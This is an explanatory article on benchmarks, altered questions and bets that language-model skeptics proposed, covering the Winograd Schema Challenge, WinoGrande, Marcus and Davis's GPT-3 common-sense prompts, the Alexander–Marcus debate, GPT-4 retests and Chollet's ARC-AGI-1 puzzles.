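# Tests proposed by language model skeptics and how models performed on them

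## What skeptics claimed and how a test could bear on it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Since the early ones appeared, a number of scientists have argued that a system trained this way must lack some ability that people have, such as common sense, planning, or the capacity to work out an unfamiliar rule. Some predicted that the models would fail at specific tasks, and a few bet money on it.

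A skeptic here is someone who holds that language models lack a specific ability, however fluent they are. A skeptic need not doubt artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is among the best-known skeptics. Yet he said in an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, though he thinks they will need a different design.

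### How the models work and where they should fail

A language model is trained on a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, but Millière and Buckner explain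 in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that after billions of these steps the model predicts very well across its training text.

To turn this predictor into a chatbot, developers have people rank alternative answers, then use the rankings to train the model further toward the kind people prefer. After that the parameters normally stay fixed, so what a user types affects the answer but doesn't change the model.

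A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof, so developers can reward correct work of this kind without a human rater. Some systems also generate many candidate solutions and use a second network to pick the best. Writing out steps and generating candidates both use what researchers call test-time compute, meaning computation done when a user poses a problem rather than during training. LeCun told Manyika that systems which search in this way are "no longer pure LLMs". On that view, a prediction made about language models in 2022 may concern a different kind of system from the one tested in 2026.

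François Chollet, a software engineer who began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests in 2019, gives a reason to expect models to fail at some problems. In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which gives sensible values near the data points but is unconstrained far from them. A model's difficulty with a problem should therefore depend on how unfamiliar the problem is, and hardly at all on how complex it is. He reports that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. It gave the answer to a trick question, common on the web, in which both weights are one kilo.

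Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had made a similar argument about the much smaller networks of the 1990s. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) summarizes his later version as a distinction between interpolation (prediction between known examples) and extrapolation (prediction beyond them). Marcus held that deep learning could only interpolate. His favorite illustrations come from grammar. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recalls the sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Nobody had heard that verb before, but any English speaker can form its past tense, because the rule "add -ed" applies however strange a verb sounds. A system that relies on similarity to stored examples has few that resemble such a verb.

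This is a reason to expect models to fail on some tasks, but it doesn't identify which ones. Because the training text runs to trillions of tokens, it is hard to tell what lies outside it. Millière and Buckner also warn against the Redescription Fallacy, the inference that a system cannot have an ability because its workings can be described in simple terms. A piano, for example, can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. They argue that models can blend patterns from their training into new outputs, and that experiments are needed to determine how far this ability extends.

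### What each skeptic found missing

Marcus thinks the missing ingredient is abstract rules that operate on symbols, as in algebra. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he calls the dispute over symbols perhaps the most fundamental in the field for nearly 70 years. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, has focused mostly on common sense. After a blogger reported that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense, Davis (2022) ran an experiment to test his suspicion that it was instead telling ordinary questions from odd ones.

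Chollet argues that models cannot efficiently learn skills that nobody prepared them for. Mitchell argues that they lack humanlike concepts, the inner models of things and causes that let a person apply an idea from one situation to another. LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets them predict the results of their actions and so plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has focused on planning. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot plan or check their own plans without help.

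Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says that language models have no access to meaning. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, denied that they were conscious in a 2022 Economist essay, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He has since revised his views (see the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*).

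The skeptics hold different positions. Marcus wants symbolic rules built into AI systems, whereas LeCun wants another kind of neural network, one that predicts in terms of abstractions and ignores unpredictable detail. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* reports that in 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning blamed language itself, which in their view holds only a small part of human knowledge. Kambhampati accepts using language models as a source of ideas, provided that separate software checks the results. So a test result that counts against one skeptic's claim may not affect another's. For example, a model that planned flawlessly would count against Kambhampati's position but would not help settle whether the model was conscious.

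### Three claims and what a test can do to each

Arguments about language models often conflate three claims. The first is that models cannot do a given task. The second is that they can do it, but only by pattern matching, which means relying on similarity to training examples instead of working out a rule and applying it to a new case. The third is that models do not understand, no matter what tasks they can do.

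*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example that helps to distinguish these claims. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. The score refutes the claim that LOOK-UP could not predict falls, but it does not show that LOOK-UP has no rule. To find that out, a tester would have to try times missing from the table. Whether either program understands falling objects depends on what understanding is. LOOK-UP is ahead if understanding consists in performance, but EQUATION is ahead if it consists in having the right internal structure, in which case the score is only indirect evidence.

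The claim that a test can refute outright is therefore that models are unable to do something, and one clear success under agreed conditions is enough to refute it. A failure shows only that a particular model failed in a particular set-up, and no number of failures can establish that every later model will fail too. People can also dispute which system the claim was about, as LeCun's remark on "pure" models shows.

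If models rely on pattern matching, as skeptics claim, they should score well on familiar problems and much worse when the surface details change. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has read lists of interview questions. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a similar case, in which Google's early model BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Certain words in the answer options, such as "not", hinted at the right one, and when researchers removed this clue, BERT did no better than chance.

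If a model does just as well on the changed problems, though, the claim loses support, but its defender can still suspect that the model used a subtler clue. Mitchell and Krakauer thought it possible that any test would contain correlations complex enough to permit near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If a defender could always give that reply, no result could count against the claim. To make it testable, a skeptic has to say beforehand which change would defeat memory, and accept the result. Mitchell and Krakauer also asked whether correlations on such a scale should still be called shortcuts if they gave a system abilities equivalent to understanding.

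Whether a test can bear on a claim about understanding depends largely on whether the skeptic argues from evidence or from definition. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation because it sees only the expressions. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them from the statistics of their messages. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other castaway is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

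Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this kind of position axiomatic rejection. He points out that if models cannot understand by definition, then any comprehension test that a model passes must be a bad test. Trott leans toward the "duck test", which judges by behavior, but he concedes that a task may be solvable by simpler means than its designers intended. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this problem, an imaginary machine that stores a reply to everything a questioner could say. It would converse like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent.

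But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". When they typed the castaway's plea into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!" Tests can refute this prediction, but not the argument from definition. A pass might not refute the prediction either if the model was trained on images as well as text, as many current models are, because they allow that systems trained on more than text might reach partial understanding. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could.

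### Benchmarks, altered problems and bets

The challenges took three forms. One was the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Every system gets the same problems, so scores are easy to compare. The main weakness of benchmarks is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that its training data included the older problems. The obvious defense is to keep test items hidden. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that the tasks should also be unknown to the system's developers, that the test's designers should list the prior knowledge it assumes, and that nobody should be able to raise a score with unlimited practice data.

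A benchmark also needs a human baseline, meaning results from people who attempted the same items under comparable conditions. Without one, a model's low score may only mean that the questions are confusing. Even a well-made benchmark eventually reaches saturation, when the top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another.

An easier test is to take a well-known riddle or exam question and change a number, a name or a condition so that the remembered answer no longer fits. The test is fair only if the change doesn't make the problem itself harder. Kambhampati's group could check this when it disguised the names of actions and objects in planning problems, because conventional planning software, which ignores what the names mean, did as well as before. Riddles rarely allow such a clear check, so the tester should also give the altered version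 to people. Altered questions become less useful once published, because they can enter the next model's training data, and Chollet complains that companies employ thousands of people to find and patch such failures one at a time. A later success on the identical question still refutes the claim that models cannot answer it, but testing for pattern matching requires new variants.

In a dated bet, a skeptic and an opponent agree on a feat, a deadline and a stake, and usually on who will judge. The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, covers ten tasks. A bet makes the skeptic state in advance what would prove them wrong, which essays seldom do, but the result then depends on the wording. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, gives an example of loose wording. A podcaster asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how soon an AI could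 build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang said it already could, and added "you didn't say forever," meaning that the company need not last.

All three forms require agreement on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. The same model may fail at long multiplication unaided but succeed with a calculator. The person prompting the model can also influence the result. Kambhampati warns of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Similarly, someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting a model until it produces that answer is helping the model.

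Several of the tests and bets concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hardest of the terms to define. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions that Kahn surveys compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. ARC Prize, the organization behind Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human does. LeCun dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence itself specialized. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that a benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzle, as Chollet's is, may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

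## Common-sense questions, 2012 to 2023

Many early challenges tested common sense, the everyday knowledge that people seldom write down because everybody has it. Skeptics thought a system trained on text would therefore miss it. The best-known common-sense test of the 2010s was a puzzle about pronouns.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and published a fuller account with Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. People understand both sentences without effort. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language contained the first example. Levesque's own example is better known: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it"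 means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why the designers thought word statistics would be useless. The test would use one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chose the most recently mentioned noun would be right about one sentence of the pair and wrong about the other, so it would average 50%. The same holds for any clue that the two sentences share. The only other clue is the switched word, so the designers tried to avoid words that often appear with one of the nouns. They ruled out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. For the trophy sentence, a program seemed to need to know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

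Levesque hoped that his test would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots such as Eugene Goostman, which was plainly not intelligent, had won such contests. A pronoun question has a right answer, so nobody has to judge whether the machine seemed human.

The only contest took place in 2016. Six systems attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems drawn from existing texts. Most entrants had programmed their systems with the knowledge needed for the published examples, and these systems did no better than chance on new ones. The best system scored 58%. According to the organizers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the contest never reached its second round.

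Language models changed this within three years. In 2018 two researchers at Google, Trinh and Le, replaced the pronoun with each of the candidate nouns in turn and had a language model calculate which of the resulting sentences was more probable. Later teams used larger models, and some gave them extra training on similar pronoun problems. These are the scores that Kocijan and colleagues list for the standard set of 273 sentences:

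| System | Year | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules combined with web searches | 2018 | No | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le's language models | 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT | 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another. A third study got 86.5%, though its report doesn't describe the method.

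The 273 sentences had been on a public web page for years, so training data could have included them. Memorization can't fully explain the high scores, however. The organizers of GLUE, a collection of language tests, used Winograd sentences that nobody had released before. In 2018 systems based on BERT did no better on them than a program that always gave the most common answer. By June 2019 the top score was 89%. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a page of failures he collected in 2022, Davis mentions that he also tried some schemas and was by then confident that GPT-3 would do well.

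### WinoGrande, a harder version

One suspicion was that the sentences contained clues their writers had overlooked. About 13.5% of the originals could be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such clues automatically. They paid crowd workers to write about 77,000 questions in matched pairs and kept the 53,000 that passed other workers' checks. They then used RoBERTa to convert the sentences into lists of numbers and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. They discarded questions that the classifiers answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time, because these probably contained a shortcut. They repeated this until few such questions remained.

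The filter caught patterns that a person might miss. In one discarded pair, both sentences said that William climbed beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. "Weak" goes with "beginner" and "strong" with "advanced", so a program can answer by matching negative words with negative and positive with positive, without knowing anything about climbing.

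About 12,000 questions remained. People answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly, while RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on some 41,000 examples and 59% after training on 800. Training on the larger set also raised its score on the original Winograd sentences to the 90.1% in the table. Sakaguchi's team warned that this gain might reflect shortcuts in the older tests rather than an improvement in the model's common sense.

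The gap closed quickly, and by 2021 a model with additional training had reached 91.3%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt, according to figures collected in *WinoWhat* (2025). Kocijan and colleagues also found faults in the questions. One asked whether tables or tablecloths were square in a sentence that had already mentioned square tablecloths. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost their partner, because the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. This weakened the test, since the pairing had guaranteed that shared clues would cancel out.

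### The makers' verdict

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* accepts that the challenge "has largely been overcome". Two of the five people who wrote it, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped create the test, and a third, Marcus, was the best-known critic of the kind of system that passed it. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but the five no longer think it an adequate test of common sense. They write that their mistake was to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a computer must do so too.

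People had objected to the challenge long before any machine came close to passing it. This weakens the charge that skeptics moved the goalposts by disowning the test once a machine passed. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "very smart engineering types" looking for clever tricks, who would solve it without addressing the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a pass would convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he trained the BERT system in the table.

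The evidence that the winning systems lacked common sense is weaker than the evidence that the test was too narrow. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others, in which scores dropped significantly after the team tightened the marking and changed the form of the task and the training. They also report that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right explanation. But they concede that Elazar's team studied only systems trained specifically for the task, whereas GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training. Their argument that models like GPT-3 lacked common sense rests largely on mistakes the models made outside the test, including those that Marcus and Davis had been collecting.

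### Questions written to break GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus published his main set of questions for GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which appeared in The Gradient in January 2020. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text and had no built-in grammar or notion of space, time or objects, so Marcus treated it as a test of the idea, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience.

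GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, so Marcus gave it unfinished statements. When the text described two trophies on a table and the addition of another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens and Italian for someone from Rome, but it gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. Of five smaller places he tried, it matched only one to the expected language. It got 20.6% right on a pilot benchmark of his. Marcus concluded that such systems had no real sense of time, place or causality, and that it was time to invest in different approaches.

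GPT-3 came out a few months later with about a hundred times as many parameters. A reader on the forum LessWrong retried Marcus's earlier examples and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that GPT-3 handled all of them well. But the reader had set the questions in a scene where the physicist Stephen Hawking answers "clearly and correctly", so the prompt called for correct answers in a way that the bare sentences Marcus gave GPT-2 had not.

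Marcus and Davis responded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) with a new set of failures. OpenAI had not given them access, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

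*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, lists 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. Marcus and Davis published everything online, so readers can check how they counted. The tests covered only about 80 different prompts, because they ran most prompts at two "temperature" settings. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable continuation, while at higher temperatures it picks partly at random. The setting could change whether GPT-3 answered correctly. One prompt described a child born when the mother was in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo. GPT-3 answered that the child was born in Barcelona at temperature zero, and in Tokyo at the other setting.

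Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and kept only those the game got wrong. The collection shows that GPT-3 failed at common sense often enough for two people to find dozens of examples, but because the prompts were chosen this way, the 45% figure isn't an estimate of how often it failed in general.

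Marcus and Davis also varied the juice prompt. At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuations had the drinker end up in the hospital after swallowing bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. But the drinker also died after swallowing grape juice, so the three correct answers probably didn't depend much on knowledge of the liquids. A story in which someone absentmindedly adds something to a drink, can't smell it and swallows it usually ends badly, and GPT-3 wrote a bad ending whatever the ingredient was. Pattern matching should produce this result, which can be seen by comparing the answers but not by counting how many were right.

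### The bear, the table and the bridge

Other skeptics offered single examples. Bender and Koller's was GPT-2's threatening reply to the castaway chased by a bear, which was weak evidence for their argument about the octopus. GPT-2 wasn't trained to answer questions, and a threat might well come next in a thriller. The octopus had also seen only two castaways' messages, whereas the web is full of advice about bears, which a current chatbot will readily repeat. Such a reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained on text would fail a sensitive enough test, because repeating hikers' advice doesn't require knowing what a bear is. A more sensitive test would describe a danger and some materials that nobody had written about together.

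LeCun made a bolder prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said he believed that no text anywhere explains this, and that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Users later posted correct answers from ChatGPT. The first version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which handled only text, so pictures and video don't explain the success. These trials were informal and the question had become well known, so a more careful tester would have changed the objects and the motion. But LeCun's claim that no amount of text would be enough is hard to maintain, because a model can infer this fact from the many descriptions of people carrying trays and pushing carts.

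For a 2022 essay in The Economist, Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. It also said that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter thought that GPT-3 was unaware of its own cluelessness. However, asking when something happened implies that it did happen, and the prompt didn't invite GPT-3 to object. When a prompt did invite objections, GPT-3 could reject much of the nonsense, although Davis suspected that it was rejecting whatever sounded odd. Later chatbots generally point out that the bridge was never in Egypt.

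### Alexander and Marcus on fixed failures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used Marcus's questions to make a more general argument in *My Bet*, where he explained why he had just bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome their mistakes. He argued that Marcus kept listing simple things that a model couldn't do, concluding that they required real intelligence, and then producing a new list once a bigger model of the same kind could do them.

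Alexander gave the old prompts to the then-current version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it a score of 4.5. For the dining table question, its answer was to remove the table's legs, whereas the original GPT-3 had removed the top half of the door. He also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's questions to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

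Alexander thought some of the remaining failures were due to the questions. Marcus expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end with "English". But Americans don't normally tell each other that they speak fluent English, and GPT-3 wrote "Spanish" and went on to describe a proud Latina from New Jersey. When Alexander asked what the first language of someone from Trenton would most likely be, it answered English. A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt didn't call for it, and with Marcus's unfinished sentences it was often unclear which.

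In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that many of the examples no longer made models fail, but he didn't think this mattered much. The 2020 article had listed failures in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and non sequiturs, and he thought all these kinds of failure remained. Larger models made fewer mistakes because they had been trained on more word sequences, but in his view they still had no model of the world, and anyone who tried could make them fail. Davis had just done so by telling GPT-3 that a cow died yesterday and asking when it would be alive again. GPT-3 generated step-by-step reasoning that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months.

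Davis also noticed that Alexander had retested only the prompts GPT-3 used to get wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, this time with 80 prompts at one setting. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. Some answers had become worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log that starts with six, loses two and gains three, GPT-3 correctly gave seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

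The objection is strong for Alexander's comparison of two versions of GPT-3. Suppose the model had an even chance of getting each prompt right in both years. Retesting six old failures would then produce three correct answers on average without any improvement, and four or five would not be very surprising. The objection is much weaker for his comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3. If GPT-2's 20.6% on Marcus's benchmark is a rough guide, luck would have fixed about two of the nine failures, but Alexander counted at least five fixed. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

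But the rerun was not a proper measurement either. In 2020 Marcus and Davis had firmly discouraged anyone from using this collection to track progress, and it had not become more representative since. They also marked the answers themselves, knowing which model had written them. They acknowledged that the bizarre answers had mostly gone and that the remaining errors were subtler, an improvement that barely shows in the totals. In the 2022 answers to the juice prompts, for example, the person who had added bleach noticed the taste and spat it out, while the one who had added grape juice learned that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. Davis and Marcus marked the grape juice answer as flawed, but GPT-3 was now treating bleach and grape juice differently, which it had failed to do two years before.

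### GPT-4 and the published prompts

Marcus offered Alexander a bet of his own. He predicted that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and if the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected GPT-4 to make many mistakes.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's article, including those GPT-3 had still gotten wrong. The writer, who also judged the answers, first told GPT-4 to complete each prompt in 50 words or less.

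By then the prompts had been circulating for up to three years, and a commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had put them in the training data. Marcus had raised the same possibility in 2022. If OpenAI had merely collected web pages, GPT-4 would have been trained on the prompts alongside the wrong answers that Marcus and Alexander had published. Another commenter pointed out that a system which only copied word patterns wouldn't obviously learn the right answers from this. Publication hadn't helped GPT-3 much either. It scored only 50% in 2022 on prompts that had been online for nearly two years, though its training text may have ended too early to include them.

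The other possibility is that OpenAI's staff wrote correct answers to known failures and trained the model on those. Outsiders could not rule this out. Marcus complained in a piece on GPT-4's successes and failures that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. The best check available was to change the questions. The LessWrong writer reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, but with so few rewordings this is only weak evidence against simple memorization.

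Failures were still easy to find, and Marcus would probably have won his bet. He soon posted mistakes that GPT-4 made when asked to pick out the third word or letter in a piece of text. Commenters blamed the way these models receive text, in tokens rather than single letters, which would make such questions a poor test of common sense. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, acknowledged a very substantial improvement over GPT-3.5 but argued that GPT-4 could not reason, based on a detailed study of its answers to 21 varied problems.

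Alexander and Marcus were making compatible claims, so a win would have settled little. Alexander predicted that the particular failures on a list would go away, as they had by 2023, and Marcus predicted that new ones would turn up, as they did. Alexander had also said that nothing in his article proved Marcus wrong about real intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, also a skeptic, made a similar point in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders, but added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

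Marcus's claim that the models lacked a world model was harder to test. He allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt and that it might take three paragraphs to trip it up instead of one. On those terms, fewer errors would not count against his claim as long as some remained, and people make errors too. A LessWrong commenter suggested a fairer standard. If a class of problems will stay hard for language models, a skeptic should be able to build a benchmark from it that each new model fails. The questions would have to be new to every model, chosen without regard to whether the previous model got them wrong, and given to people as well. Neither Marcus's lists nor Alexander's retests met those conditions.

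## The first ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to December 2024

In 2019 François Chollet published a benchmark that came closer to those conditions, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 wordless puzzles he made by hand. He based the puzzles on a theory of intelligence, checked that people could solve them, and kept some of them secret. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

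### Why Chollet distrusted skill

AI researchers had usually measured progress by skill at tasks such as chess or video games. Chollet objected that developers can "buy" skill without making a system more intelligent. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or give the system almost unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, less skilled players found reliable ways to win.

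Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game with abilities that also work for other things. A machine can play equally well using methods that are useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

He also gave this definition a mathematical form. Each task that a system learns contributes

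value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to its intelligence, which is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is a weight for how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level at which the task counts as solved. The other terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the shortest program that solves the task:

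- Priors are the fraction of that program that the system in effect already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same length.
- Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. It is zero if the simplest way to get the examples right also works on the test.

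Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level. One starts with 80% of the solution, gets 10% from practice and supplies the last 10% itself, so its fraction is 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The other starts with 10%, gets 40% from practice and supplies 50% itself, so its fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. On this task the second system counts as nine times as intelligent, though both would score the same on a skill test. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training and gives no credit for those that leave the system short of the required skill.

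Nobody can calculate this exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to designing tests and didn't claim it was the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

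ARC doesn't use the formula either. A system's score is the percentage of puzzles it solves, which measures skill. On Chollet's theory, the score is good evidence of intelligence only if neither the system nor its developers have practiced much on similar puzzles.

### How a puzzle works

Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same knowledge so that they could be compared fairly. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire in early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and affect each other by contact, that some things pursue goals, that small collections can be counted and compared, and that shapes have an inside, an outside and symmetries. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. Each follows a different rule, so remembering the answer to one should not help with the next.

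A puzzle consists of grids of colored cells, with up to ten colors and up to 30 cells on a side. The solver usually sees about three examples, each showing an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it, and then has to apply the rule to a new input. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this a visual analogy because the new grid has to change in the same way as the example grids.

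Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from Chollet's paper. Each grid is a row of seven cells, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R · · · B · ·` | `· · · R B · ·` |
| Example 2 | `· R · B · · ·` | `· · R B · · ·` |
| Example 3 | `· · B · · · R` | `· · B R · · ·` |
| Test | `· B · · · R R` | ? |

Example 1 fits at least four rules. Red might move three cells to the right, move to the fourth cell, move right until it touches blue, or move toward blue until they touch. In example 2, red moves only one cell and stops in the third, so it isn't moving a fixed distance or to a fixed place. In example 3, it moves left, so the rule can't be to move right. The only one of the four rules that fits all three examples is that red moves toward blue until they touch.

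Unlike the examples, the test grid has two red cells side by side. A person sees them as one object that keeps its shape as it moves, so the answer is `· B R R · · ·`. But a program could also fit all three examples with the rule "clear the red and put one red cell next to blue, on the side it came from", and the program would then answer `· B R · · · ·`. Both rules fit the examples, so the solver needs core knowledge about objects to prefer the right one.

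A solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and an answer with a single wrong cell scores nothing. If a puzzle has more than one test grid, all the answers must be right. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test grid, and later contests allowed two.

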